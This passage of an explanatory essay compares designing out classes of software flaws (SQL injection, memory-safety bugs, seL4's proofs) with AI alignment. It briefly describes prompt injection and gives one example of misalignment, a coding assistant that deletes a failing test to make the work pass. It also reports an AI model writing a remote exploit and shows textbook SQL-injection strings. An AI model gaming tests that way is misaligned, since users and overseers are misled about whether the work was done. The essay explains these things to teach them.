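# Removing whole classes of software flaws by design, and whether AI alignment can do the same

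## What it means to remove a class of flaws instead of patching

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not permit, such as hand over another customer's records or open an account without the password. Most security work consists of finding and repairing such flaws one at a time. In a few cases, engineers have instead changed how they build software so that a whole class of flaws can no longer occur or take effect.

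AI systems have their own kinds of failure, and their developers also mostly find and correct them case by case. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and one question it faces is whether developers could design out some kinds of failure instead. The comparison with security only helps if its terms are clear, so this section defines them first.

### Classes, patches and mitigations

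A vulnerability class is a set of flaws that share one cause. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a list in its memory, form one class, however different the programs are. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of such causes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). It held 956 of them according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026). A separate register lists individual vulnerabilities as CVE records, which are far more numerous. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) drew on 39,080 of these records for one year's ranking.

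A patch repairs one known flaw but leaves any others of its class in place, and it does not show how many remain. Between 31 May and 15 June 2023, Progress issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities in its file-transfer product MOVEit. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) recounts that during that period the criminal group Cl0p claimed responsibility for exploiting the flaws. The security firm Emsisoft estimated that the attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people.

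A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit, or less harmful, without removing it. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for web security, recommends giving each web application a database account with only the rights it needs. An attacker who injects SQL through a page that only reads one table can then still read that table but cannot delete the others.

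A class of flaws is removed by construction when a system is built so that no instance can occur while the stated assumptions hold. *What is memory safety and why does it matter?*, from Prossimo, a project that promotes safer programming languages, applies this idea to flaws in how programs use memory. It explains that hardening measures make attacks more difficult, whereas some languages do not let programmers introduce these flaws at all.

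### A login page, built two ways

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. Suppose a website keeps its users in a table called `users`. When a visitor types a name and a password, the site has to ask the database whether any row of the table matches. The obvious way to write the question is to join pieces of text, some from the programmer and some from the visitor:

```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
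"' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

(A careful site would compare scrambled passwords and not plain ones. The example leaves that out.) If Alice types her name and the password `rosebud`, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rosebud'
```

In English: find the rows where the name is alice and the password is rosebud. If a row comes back, the site lets her in. Now an attacker types `admin' --` as the name and `x` as the password. The joined text becomes:

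```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' --' AND password = 'x'
```

The quotation mark that the attacker typed ends the name early. Two hyphens open a comment in standard SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. The remaining query returns the administrator's row, and the attacker is logged in. The database did not malfunction, in the sense that it ran exactly the query it received. This attack, called SQL injection, works because the visitor's text and the programmer's text reach the database as one string, so the visitor can supply SQL syntax as well as a name.

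The site's owner could patch this by rejecting any name that contains two hyphens. The attacker then types `admin' OR '1'='1`, which has no hyphens, and gets the administrator's row again. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so matching the name is now enough to return the row.

A better repair is escaping, which doubles every quotation mark in the input so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, the hacker rain.forest.puppy (1998) showed that escaping doesn't protect fields that hold numbers. One kind of Microsoft web page doubled quotation marks automatically, but his attack still worked on those fields. SQL doesn't require quotation marks around numbers, so an attacker can type `5551212 select * from table1` into a phone-number field and add a command without using a quotation mark. OWASP lists escaping last among its four main defences, strongly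 discourages it, and will not guarantee that it stops every injection.

The parameterised query starts from the other end. The programmer writes the whole question in advance, with question marks where the visitor's values will go:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The database first parses this text as a search of one table with two comparisons, both of which must hold. The program then sends the name and the password, which the database uses only as values to compare. If the attacker types `admin' --`, the database searches for a user whose name is those nine characters. No such user exists, so the login fails.

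This holds for every input, not just the two or three tried here. Let A and B be the programmer's text before and after the name, and let x be whatever the visitor types. In the joined version, the structure of the query is parse(A + x + B), so an attacker can look for an x that changes it. In the parameterised version, the structure is parse(T), where T is the template with the question marks. Since T does not contain x, the structure is the same for every x. This argument does not depend on a list of known tricks, such as those using quotation marks or hyphens, so it also covers tricks nobody has invented yet.

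That guarantee covers each parameterised query, not the whole application. An application with ninety-nine parameterised queries and one built by joining strings still contains this class of flaw. OWASP points out that table names, column names and the keyword that sets the sort order cannot be slots. For these, the advice is to let the visitor's choice select among pieces of text that the programmer wrote. Parameterised queries also don't stop a visitor from changing the account number in a request from her own to her neighbour's. The number is a legal value that she has no right to use, so this is a different class of flaw from injection and needs a different remedy.

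### From 1998 to the current figures

The remedy is about as old as the public discussion of the problem. The article by rain.forest.puppy came out in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998. He wrote that a colleague had told Microsoft about the trick, and that Microsoft replied that it was not a problem. He ended by advising readers to keep raw SQL out of web applications and to pass user input as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. A little over a year later he published *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000), which describes using the technique against a well-known security site.

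Adoption took much longer. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used SQL and few had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and he describes the flaw as now rare on websites. In *Awareness for Web Security*, Wenz gives another reason, which has little to do with programmers becoming more careful. Many applications have replaced hand-written SQL with an object-relational mapper, a library that writes the queries for them. This makes injection much harder, though not impossible.

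Some current figures seem to contradict this. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before, and the number of records that name it as the cause rose by almost 1,000. Chapuis (2025), in *CVE Statistics*, counted 400 SQL injections among 4,312 new records on his site in April 2025, about 9%. But OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from over 2.8 million applications, moved injection flaws as a group down from third to fifth and labelled SQL injection "low frequency/high impact".

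MITRE ties the rise to growth in records overall and to thinner labelling in the 2024 data. That is part of the answer, but the difference in what each source counts probably explains more. A CVE record stands for a flaw in a product, however many people use it, while OWASP counts the applications in which testers found at least one instance. A class can therefore become rare on the websites people use and still turn up constantly in small or old products whose programmers build queries by joining strings. One 2025 record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes an injection through the username field of a sign-in page, the same textbook case described above, more than 25 years later. Larger vendors' products are also affected. An October 2025 record in the vulnerability database GCVE describes a flaw in Ivanti Endpoint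 Manager, a commercial product for administering company computers, that let a logged-in attacker read arbitrary data from the database.

Parameterised queries remove SQL injection flaws wherever programmers use them, but SQL doesn't require programmers to do so. After the MOVEit attacks, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the FBI complained that manufacturers were still shipping software with this defect, even though it had been documented for two decades and effective remedies were available (CISA, 2024).

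### How a trained model differs from a program

Someone can find the line that causes the trouble in the login page and replace it, but a trained AI model has no such line. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or fragment of a word) with the actual next token, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds use other measures of success, such as a score for answers that human raters preferred.

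Developers write the training program and choose the data and the measure to optimise, but the optimisation produces the model's behaviour. No line of code in the model specifies when it declines a request, or how it treats an instruction inside an email it was asked to summarise (prompt injection). These dispositions are spread across the model's parameters, and researchers can so far decode them only in part. To remove an unwanted behaviour, developers therefore usually train the model further, then test whether it still appears on the inputs that testers think to try. Engineers can still reason about the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that controls which files it can open, as they would about any other program.

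Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. A small example is a coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed. Misalignment differs from a vulnerability in two ways. It needs no attacker, since a system can go wrong even when everyone involved is acting in good faith. It is also defined by what people intended, which they have rarely written down in full, whereas SQL injection is defined by the structure of a query, which a parser computes.

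### Four questions to put to each case

The following questions generalise the reasons parameterised queries work. They don't come from a published standard, and they apply equally to a database, an operating system and a language model.

1. Can anyone define the flaw precisely? A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and without one nobody can establish that a flaw is absent. For SQL injection the definition exists. The catalogue entry reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')* describes a product that builds a command from outside input and fails to neutralise the elements that could modify the command.

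2. Does a mechanism exclude the flaw for every input? Passing a million test attacks is evidence about those million, and perhaps about others like them. The parse(T) argument covers inputs that nobody has thought of.

3. What is in the trusted base? This term covers everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold and that the guarantee does not itself check. For the login page it includes the database engine and the library that carries the template and the values to it. A bug in either could mix the two together again, and the programmer's query would look just as safe as before.

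4. What are the costs and exceptions? New parameterised queries cost next to nothing, and OWASP considers them easier to understand than joined ones. The expense lies in old code that somebody has to find and rewrite, and the exceptions are the table names, column names and sort orders that no slot can hold.

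## Memory-safe languages and the Android record

SQL lets programmers build a query safely but doesn't make them do it. A programming language can be stricter, because its compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor) can reject code that breaks a rule. The largest trial of that idea concerns memory safety, which means that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use, and only while it is allowed to use it. According to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Memory Safety* (2023), memory-safety flaws make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft and to Google's Chrome team. The committee adds that the proportion may differ among the flaws that attackers exploit.

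### Two ways to misuse memory

These two lines are in C, the language of most operating systems:

```c
char name[8];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line reserves eight bytes for a name. The second copies a visitor's input into them until it reaches the byte that marks the end of the text, without checking whether the input fits. If the visitor types twenty characters, the copy runs past the end of `name` and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it. That often includes the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function finishes. An attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes can then control what the machine does next. This flaw is called a buffer overflow, and the first large internet worm used one in 1988.

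A use-after-free takes a little longer to set up:

```c
char *order = malloc(16);
strcpy(order, "pay Alice");
free(order);
char *comment = malloc(16);
fgets(comment, 16, stdin);
carry_out(order);
```

Here `malloc` gets sixteen bytes from the allocator, the code that hands out memory, and `free` returns them. When the program then requests sixteen bytes to hold a visitor's comment, the allocator may well hand out the same ones. If it does, and the visitor typed `pay Mallory`, the last line pays Mallory, because `order` still points to those bytes. The program has used memory after freeing it, whereas in an overflow it runs past the end of the memory. The advisory committee accordingly calls use-after-frees temporal flaws and overflows spatial ones.

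### How Rust excludes them

Rust is a language for the same low-level work as C. It prevents overflows with bounds checks. Every array carries its length, and the program compares each index with that length before using it. If the index is too large, the program panics, meaning it stops in a controlled way.

In 2026 the team behind Bun, a program for running JavaScript, moved it from Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes an array index, carried over from the Zig code, that was one too large. The team had compiled the old macOS and Linux versions without bounds checks, so in those versions the same mistake could have written past the end of the array. The Rust version panicked instead. A panic is still a failure, and an attacker who can trigger one at will can keep a server offline, but it doesn't give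 him control of the machine.

Ownership deals with the timing errors. Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Passing the value to another function passes the ownership too, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old name:

```rust
let order = String::from("pay Alice");
drop(order);
carry_out(&order);      // compile error: borrow of moved value
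```

Code that only needs to look at a value, or to change it briefly, can borrow it through a reference. The rule for borrowing is that a value may have any number of references that read it, or a single one that can write to it, but never both at once. The reason for the rule is easiest to see in an ordinary list:

```rust
let mut prices = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &prices[0];
prices.push(40);        // compile error: `prices` is still borrowed
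println!("{}", first);
```

If the list has no room for a fourth number, `push` moves the whole list to a larger block and frees the old one, and `first` would then point into freed memory. Sumner lists crashes like this in the old Bun. A user's code ran during a network operation and made a table rearrange itself while Bun still held pointers into the table's previous location.

The compiler also works out a lifetime for each reference, which is the part of the program where the reference may still be used, and requires the referenced value to exist throughout. A function therefore can't return a reference to one of its local variables, because those disappear when the function ends. If a function takes references to two texts and returns one of them, the programmer must declare how the result's lifetime depends on the lifetimes of the two inputs. The compiler can then check every caller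 without looking inside the function.

The compiler checks ownership and lifetimes before the program runs, so the result holds for every input, much as the parse(T) argument did for queries. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever misuse memory, so a checker that always gives an answer must either accept some faulty programs or reject some correct ones. Rust's designers chose to reject some correct ones. For example, a program can safely hold a writing reference to item 0 of a list and another to item 1, because the items don't overlap, but the compiler treats both as references to the whole list and rejects the second.

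Rust has the keyword `unsafe` for such cases, and for code that accesses hardware directly or calls a C library. Inside an `unsafe` block, the programmer may use raw pointers, which the compiler doesn't track, and becomes responsible for making sure the code is sound. For example, Rust's standard library has a function that splits a list into two non-overlapping parts, each with its own writing reference. The function checks that the split point lies inside the list, then uses `unsafe` internally, and code that calls it doesn't need `unsafe`. The trusted base of a Rust program is the compiler, every `unsafe` block (including those in its libraries) and any C code it calls. That is a lot to trust, but a reviewer can search for the keyword and read those blocks first.

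### The mitigations that came before

For about twenty years, defenders had mostly left the flaws in place and made them harder to exploit. Address randomisation loads code and data at unpredictable locations, so an attacker who can overwrite a return address doesn't know what to put there. A stack cookie is a secret number stored next to the return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the number, and the program halts when it detects the change. Control-flow integrity limits jumps to destinations the compiler approved in advance.

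The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee concluded that these mitigations made attacks harder only temporarily. It pointed to the steady growth in known memory-safety exploits, with 2023 on course to be the worst year so far. This growth is only suggestive evidence, because the count also rises when defenders get better at noticing attacks.

One case shows how the protection can fail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a search that Anthropic ran with one of its AI models. The model found a 17-year-old overflow in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The code allowed up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with room for 96. A stack cookie should have caught this, but FreeBSD's developers had used a compiler setting that adds cookies only to functions with arrays of characters,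 and this array held integers. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise where its kernel, the core of the system, sits in memory. The model then wrote a working attack that gives anyone on the internet full control of the machine.

The model had less success against Linux. It found many out-of-bounds writes in the kernel, including a good number that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of those remotely. It did succeed as a user already logged in to the machine, by chaining two to four flaws. One flaw would reveal an address, defeating the randomisation, and another would write to that address. Mitigations therefore still stop some attacks. Carlini and colleagues expect mitigations that work by making attacks tedious to become considerably weaker, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly and cheaply.

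### Why changing only the new code was enough

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, using Rust where it would otherwise have used C or C++, and Java and Kotlin elsewhere. In September 2024 Google reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the 2025 figure below 20%, with a couple of months of the year left.

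Memory-safety flaws can fall as a share of all flaws because other kinds increase, so the absolute numbers matter too. OffSeq's *Rust Adoption Drives Android Memory Safety Bugs Below 20% for First Time* gives 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. The absolute number therefore fell over the period, although it rose slightly in 2023.

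The odd thing is that Google rewrote very little. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that flaws have something like a half-life. People find and repair them at a fairly steady rate, so the older a piece of code is, the fewer it still contains. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the fraction that remains after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

In Android and Chromium, λ is about 2.5 years. Five-year-old code should therefore retain e^(−2), or 13.5%, of its original flaws, so new code should have 7.4 times its flaw density. A 2022 study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, equivalent to a λ of about four years, which lowers the factor to 3.4.

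Suppose programmers add 100 memory flaws a year to a large system. The number of hidden flaws settles at 250, because at that level repairs also run at 250/2.5 = 100 a year. If the programmers then write all new code in a safe language and change the old code only to fix bugs, about 34 of the 250 flaws remain after five years, and they are found at a rate of 14 a year. Google's simulation assumed a more gradual, ten-year transition and a codebase that doubles every six years. Memory flaws still fell sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

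Android did even better than the simulation. Google suggests that its parallel work to make the C and C++ code safer may be the reason, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe languages.

One weakness of the model is that researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only once somebody has found it, so undiscovered flaws never enter the average. With a λ of 2.5 years, about one flaw in 900 should last 17 years. But Carlini and colleagues describe many of their finds as ten or twenty years old, including a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These are different projects from Android, and a search of old code will turn up old flaws. Still, these finds suggest that the decay slows down once people have found the easy flaws, and that old code holds more flaws than the formula implies.

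### One flaw in five million lines

In 2025, Google nearly shipped its first memory-safety vulnerability in Rust. The flaw was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for AVIF images. According to the public vulnerability database entry *ASB-A-419563680* (OSV, 2025), the cause was an incorrect bounds check. An attacker could have combined the flaw with other bugs to run code on the phone remotely, without the owner doing anything. Its severity was rated 8.1 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google fixed it before any public release and assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-48530, mainly so that the patch would get priority.

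Even unpatched, the flaw would have been useless to an attacker on phones that use Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo places guard pages around large blocks of memory, and the processor stops any program that touches one. An overflow that runs straight off the end of the block always hits the guard page. The guard page also helped Google find the bug by turning silent corruption into a crash. The crash report didn't show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers down, but they have since fixed the reporting. Some manufacturers' Android phones don't use Scudo, and Vander Stoep writes that Google is working with its partners to make it mandatory.

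Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust at the time, so one flaw comes to 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, roughly 5,000 times as high. Vander Stoep more cautiously describes the reduction as over 1,000 times.

An estimate based on one flaw is imprecise. If flaws turn up independently of each other, a count of one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average between 0.025 and 5.6 flaws in that much code. The top of that range is 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A second case followed within weeks. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* describes a timing error in `unsafe` Rust in the new version of Binder, the driver through which Android's processes communicate. The error can corrupt pointers and crash the system. Counting it would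 double the estimate to 0.4 flaws per million lines and raise the top of the range to about 1.4.

The difference in age is harder to allow for. The C and C++ figure draws on a long history of reports, whereas most of Android's Rust is only a few years old, so people have had less time to look for its flaws. Google's decay model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the average line of Rust is two years old, people should have found about 55% of its flaws with a λ of 2.5 years, or 39% with a λ of four. The true density would then be two or three times the observed one, a small correction compared with the thousandfold difference. A difference in the kind of work the Rust and C++ components do could matter more, and the published density figures don't adjust for it.

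These numbers also suggest that Rust doesn't simply move the danger into its `unsafe` blocks, as many people suspect. About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. At the density of C and C++, they would contain around 200 memory flaws, of which people should have found perhaps 80 to 110, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep isn't certain why, but he points out that `unsafe` leaves most of Rust's checks on and that reviewers read those blocks with extra care.

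The advisory committee expected a move to memory-safe languages to cost money in labour, computing power and, in industries such as aviation and medicine, renewed certification. In Android, though, ongoing development took less work in Rust than in C++. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25% less time in review. For medium and large changes, Google withdrew merged Rust code about a quarter as often as merged C++ code. Many of the same engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But the Rust components are newer, and newer components are probably easier to change correctly.

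### The old code

Google could wait for the number of flaws in its old code to fall because it has the staff to keep finding and fixing them. Much of the world's C and C++ code has no such staff. GitHub alone hosts over thirteen billion lines of it, according to an essay from CHERIoT, a project that builds memory-safe hardware for small devices. The essay's author does not want to rewrite that code or pay someone else to. He also objects that safe languages are safe only as long as a program doesn't use `unsafe` or call a C library, and nearly every large program does at least one of these.

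His alternative is CHERI, a processor design in which each pointer carries its own bounds and permissions. The hardware checks them at every access, and a program can't turn a guessed address into a valid pointer. After developers recompile their C code for a CHERIoT chip, any out-of-bounds access or use-after-free causes a trap. The flaw is still in the source code, but the trap stops the access before it happens. CHERIoT also divides a program into compartments, so a faulty library can reach only the data the rest of the program shared with it.

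Memory tagging, a cheaper hardware scheme already in some phones, gives less protection. It labels each block of memory with a 4-bit number that the pointer has to match, so a guess is right one time in sixteen. An attacker who has to forge three pointers succeeds once in 4,096 attempts. One attempt on each of two billion phones would still compromise about half a million of them (the essay says five million, which looks like a slip).

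CHERI's drawback is that it needs new processors. By the essay's estimate, consumer operating systems will not be able to depend on CHERI chips until at least a decade after the chips reach the general market. For existing C and C++ code on existing hardware, the advisory committee listed partial remedies for spatial flaws, such as array types that check their bounds, but it knew of no system-wide remedy for temporal flaws short of a rewrite.

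A partial rewrite is often possible, however. *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* (Jacobs) describes one in the modem of Google's Pixel phones, which runs tens of megabytes of mostly proprietary C and C++. Google's security researchers had found more than two dozen vulnerabilities in modems of this family. Replacing all of that code wasn't realistic, so Google replaced only the part that reads DNS messages (the replies that translate internet names into addresses), because these come from outside and have a complicated format. The Rust version added 371 kilobytes. The rest of the modem still runs the old code, which attackers could reach by other routes.

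### AI as a bug finder and as a translator

AI models now find memory flaws in bulk, which changes the economics of old code. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws besides the 27-year-old one. Across all the software they searched, they reported thousands of flaws they believed were of high or critical severity, over 99% of which were still unpatched in April 2026. They concentrated on memory safety partly because the tool AddressSanitizer can confirm such flaws automatically by crashing a program when it misuses memory. When an earlier model, Opus 4.6, reported 112 bugs in the browser Firefox, all were real. Memory safety is defined precisely enough for a machine to check, which helps people find flaws as much as it helps them design flaws out.

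Mozilla, which makes Firefox, comes close to arguing that a thorough enough search for flaws could make safe languages unnecessary. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who calls the defects finite and believes defenders can at last find them all. Any single version of a program does have a finite number of flaws, but Firefox changes constantly, and a search that finds nothing more doesn't prove that nothing is left. Mozilla's own earlier search missed many flaws. As a Mozilla post in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) recounts, the collaboration with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, and two releases later Mozilla fixed 271 more that the newer model, Mythos, had found.

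The other development is the translation of existing programs into memory-safe languages. Before the move to Rust, Bun's team ran its tests with AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed the program around the clock, feeding it machine-generated inputs to provoke crashes, but use-after-free bugs kept appearing. Sumner wanted to stop fixing them one at a time, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that rewriting it by hand would take three engineers about a year. Such estimates tend to be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that the old version keeps gaining features that the new one has to copy, so nine months can turn into more than two years.

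Sumner instead had up to 64 instances of an AI model translate the code file by file. Separate instances reviewed every change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. The port took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, passed in full before the merge. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and made the model, so his account isn't neutral. Part of it has outside support, because Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the new version of Bun inside.

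The port caused 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and it left part of Bun outside Rust's memory-safety guarantee. Roughly 4% of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, largely because Bun still depends on big C and C++ libraries. In one case, the translated code passed a C library a pointer to a data structure that the library was supposed to close. The library doesn't close structures immediately, and Rust's ownership rules meant this one was freed first, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because the compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer after the call returns, but an AI reviewer caught the error. Carlini and colleagues found a related flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that isolates cloud customers who share a computer. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in one of its unsafe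 operations.

Bun is a single project with an unusually good test suite. Without such a suite, it would take longer to check whether a million lines of machine-written Rust still did what the original code did.

### Flaws that no compiler can see

Roughly 30% of the vulnerabilities in the committee's figures did not involve memory. Many are logic flaws, in which the program does what its code specifies, but that behavior is wrong. Carlini and colleagues report several, including one in a cryptography library that let an attacker bypass the check on certificates, the documents that prove a website's identity. Rust's compiler would not catch that mistake.

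The Android numbers are weak evidence of the same thing. If the 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 were 76% of the total, there were about 70 flaws of other kinds. If the 36 in 2024 were 24% of the total, there were about 114 of other kinds. The figures come from different sources and one is a projection, so the increase may not be exact, but nothing in them suggests that safe languages reduced the other kinds of flaws.

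One reply is that memory flaws were the most serious kind. Google finds them more severe than other vulnerabilities, more often remotely reachable and more often exploited. The CHERIoT essay makes the stronger claim that a single memory error can alter any data in the program, so it can break even a correct password check or a mathematically verified cryptography library. On this view, memory safety is worth having mainly because programmers can't rely on any other property of their code without it.

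Memory safety doesn't eliminate logic flaws. It has one definition that fits every program, so language designers could build it in once. Rules about who may log in or which certificates to accept differ between programs. To exclude errors in those rules, someone has to write down what the particular program should do and then prove that the code does it, as the seL4 kernel's developers set out to do.

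## seL4, an operating-system kernel proved correct

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It divides memory and processor time among the running programs, and it runs in the processor's privileged mode, where code can read or change anything in the machine. The processor confines every other program to its own memory using tables that the kernel fills in. An attacker who takes over the kernel can rewrite those tables and then alter the memory of any program, even one written entirely in Rust.

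seL4 is a kernel that an Australian research team designed with a proof in mind. Formal verification means a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, and the team completed one for seL4 in 2009. Their main paper, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, the language of individual processor instructions. Most kernels are far larger because they also contain device drivers, file systems and network code. seL4 is a microkernel, so it keeps only the mechanisms that need privileged mode, such as switching between programs and protecting their memory. Everything else runs as ordinary programs.

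### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification describes what each operation does, including its arguments, results and error messages, and leaves some choices open. For example, the scheduler decides which thread (a running strand of a program) goes next. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready, or an idle thread that does nothing.
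- The executable specification describes how the kernel does it. Here the scheduler picks by priority, and threads of equal priority take turns. The team wrote this version in Haskell, a language whose programs translate easily into mathematics.
- The C code does the same work fast enough for real use. The team translated it from the Haskell by hand.
- The binary is the machine code that a compiler produces from the C.

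The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. A person supplies the steps, and the program checks that each one follows from what came before. A user who wants to postpone a step can write `sorry` in its place. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last `sorry` on 29 July 2009.

What they proved is called refinement: every behaviour of the code is one that the specification allows. A toy scheduler with eight threads, numbered 0 to 7, shows how such a proof works. Its specification keeps a set S of the threads that are ready, and has two operations:

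- `choose` returns any member of S, or IDLE.
- `block(i)` removes thread i from S and returns OK. If i isn't between 0 and 7, it returns ERROR and leaves S alone.

The C code has no sets, so it uses an array with one entry per thread:

```c
int choose(void) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
        if (ready[i]) return i;
    return IDLE;
}

int block(int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i > 7) return ERROR;
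    ready[i] = 0;
    return OK;
}
```

Say that the array matches the set when `ready[i]` is nonzero for exactly those i that are in S. Write R(s, σ) for this match, where s is the state of the code and σ the state of the specification. The proof has to show, for every operation:

if R(s, σ) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ with the same visible result, and R(s′, σ′) holds.

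If the code for `choose` returns i, then `ready[i]` was nonzero, so i is in S and the specification allows that answer. If the code returns IDLE, the specification allows that too. When `block` is called with a valid i, the code clears that thread's entry in the array and the specification removes the thread from the set, so the two still match. If i is invalid, the code and the specification both return ERROR and change nothing. So if the array and the set match at the start, they match after any sequence of calls, including one that an attacker chooses.

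Suppose the programmer had written `i <= 8` in the loop. When no thread is ready, the code reads `ready[8]`, which lies past the end of the array. That memory could hold a nonzero number, in which case `choose` would return 8, which is not in S, so the proof fails. A test would catch the mistake only if it ran with no thread ready and a nonzero number in that memory.

A refinement proof guarantees only what the specification requires, as the toy example shows. The code above satisfies its specification, but it always picks the lowest-numbered ready thread, so thread 5 may wait forever behind thread 2. A scheduler that always returned IDLE would also satisfy the specification. seL4's abstract specification leaves its scheduler the same freedom, and only the executable specification defines the priorities.

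The real proof is much harder than the toy one because the kernel's data structures depend on each other. If the toy scheduler also kept a count of ready threads, someone would have to prove that every function that changed the array kept the count correct. A condition that must be preserved in this way is called an invariant. The team proved about 80 invariants for seL4, which took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

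If its assumptions hold, the seL4 proof rules out several classes of flaw in the kernel: buffer overflows, use of freed memory, arithmetic errors and calls that fail to return. Rust would turn an out-of-range index into a controlled stop, but the proof shows that no index in the kernel ever goes out of range. The proof holds even when user programs are hostile, because it assumes they can make any change to the memory they can access.

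The original proof stopped at the C code, so it relied on the compiler to translate that code correctly. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later step that extends the proof to the binary by using automatic tools to compare the machine code with the C. If a compiler error made the binary behave differently from the C, the comparison would fail. On processors for which this step exists, the proof therefore no longer relies on the compiler.

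### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification let one program interfere with another. The team therefore proved security theorems about the abstract specification. Because of refinement, most of these theorems also hold for the code, without having to be proved again.

These theorems depend on capabilities. A capability is a token that the kernel holds for a program. It identifies an object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. Under the integrity theorem, a program can't change memory for which it has no write capability. The kernel won't make the change on the program's behalf either (microkerneldude, *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V*, 2021).

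Confidentiality is harder to state, because a leak doesn't change the victim's memory. The usual method compares two runs of the system. Suppose program A holds a secret that program B should not learn. The two runs start out identical except for the secret, which B can't see. If B sees the same things in both runs, whatever A and B do, then B can't learn the secret.

Refinement alone doesn't preserve this property, and Klein and colleagues note that the transfer takes extra care. For example, the toy scheduler's specification allows any ready thread to run, so the code could pick thread 2 when a secret bit is 0 and thread 5 when it is 1. The specification permits both choices, but anyone who sees which thread runs learns the bit.

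Both theorems also hold only if whoever builds the system sets it up correctly, without giving two isolated programs write access to each other's memory. Confidentiality holds only between separate domains that seL4's scheduler can keep apart, not between threads in the same domain. For some versions of seL4, the project also has a verified program that sets up the capabilities from a written description when the machine starts.

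### What the proofs assume

The project publishes its assumptions, which together with the checking tools make up most of the trusted base. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them as follows:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
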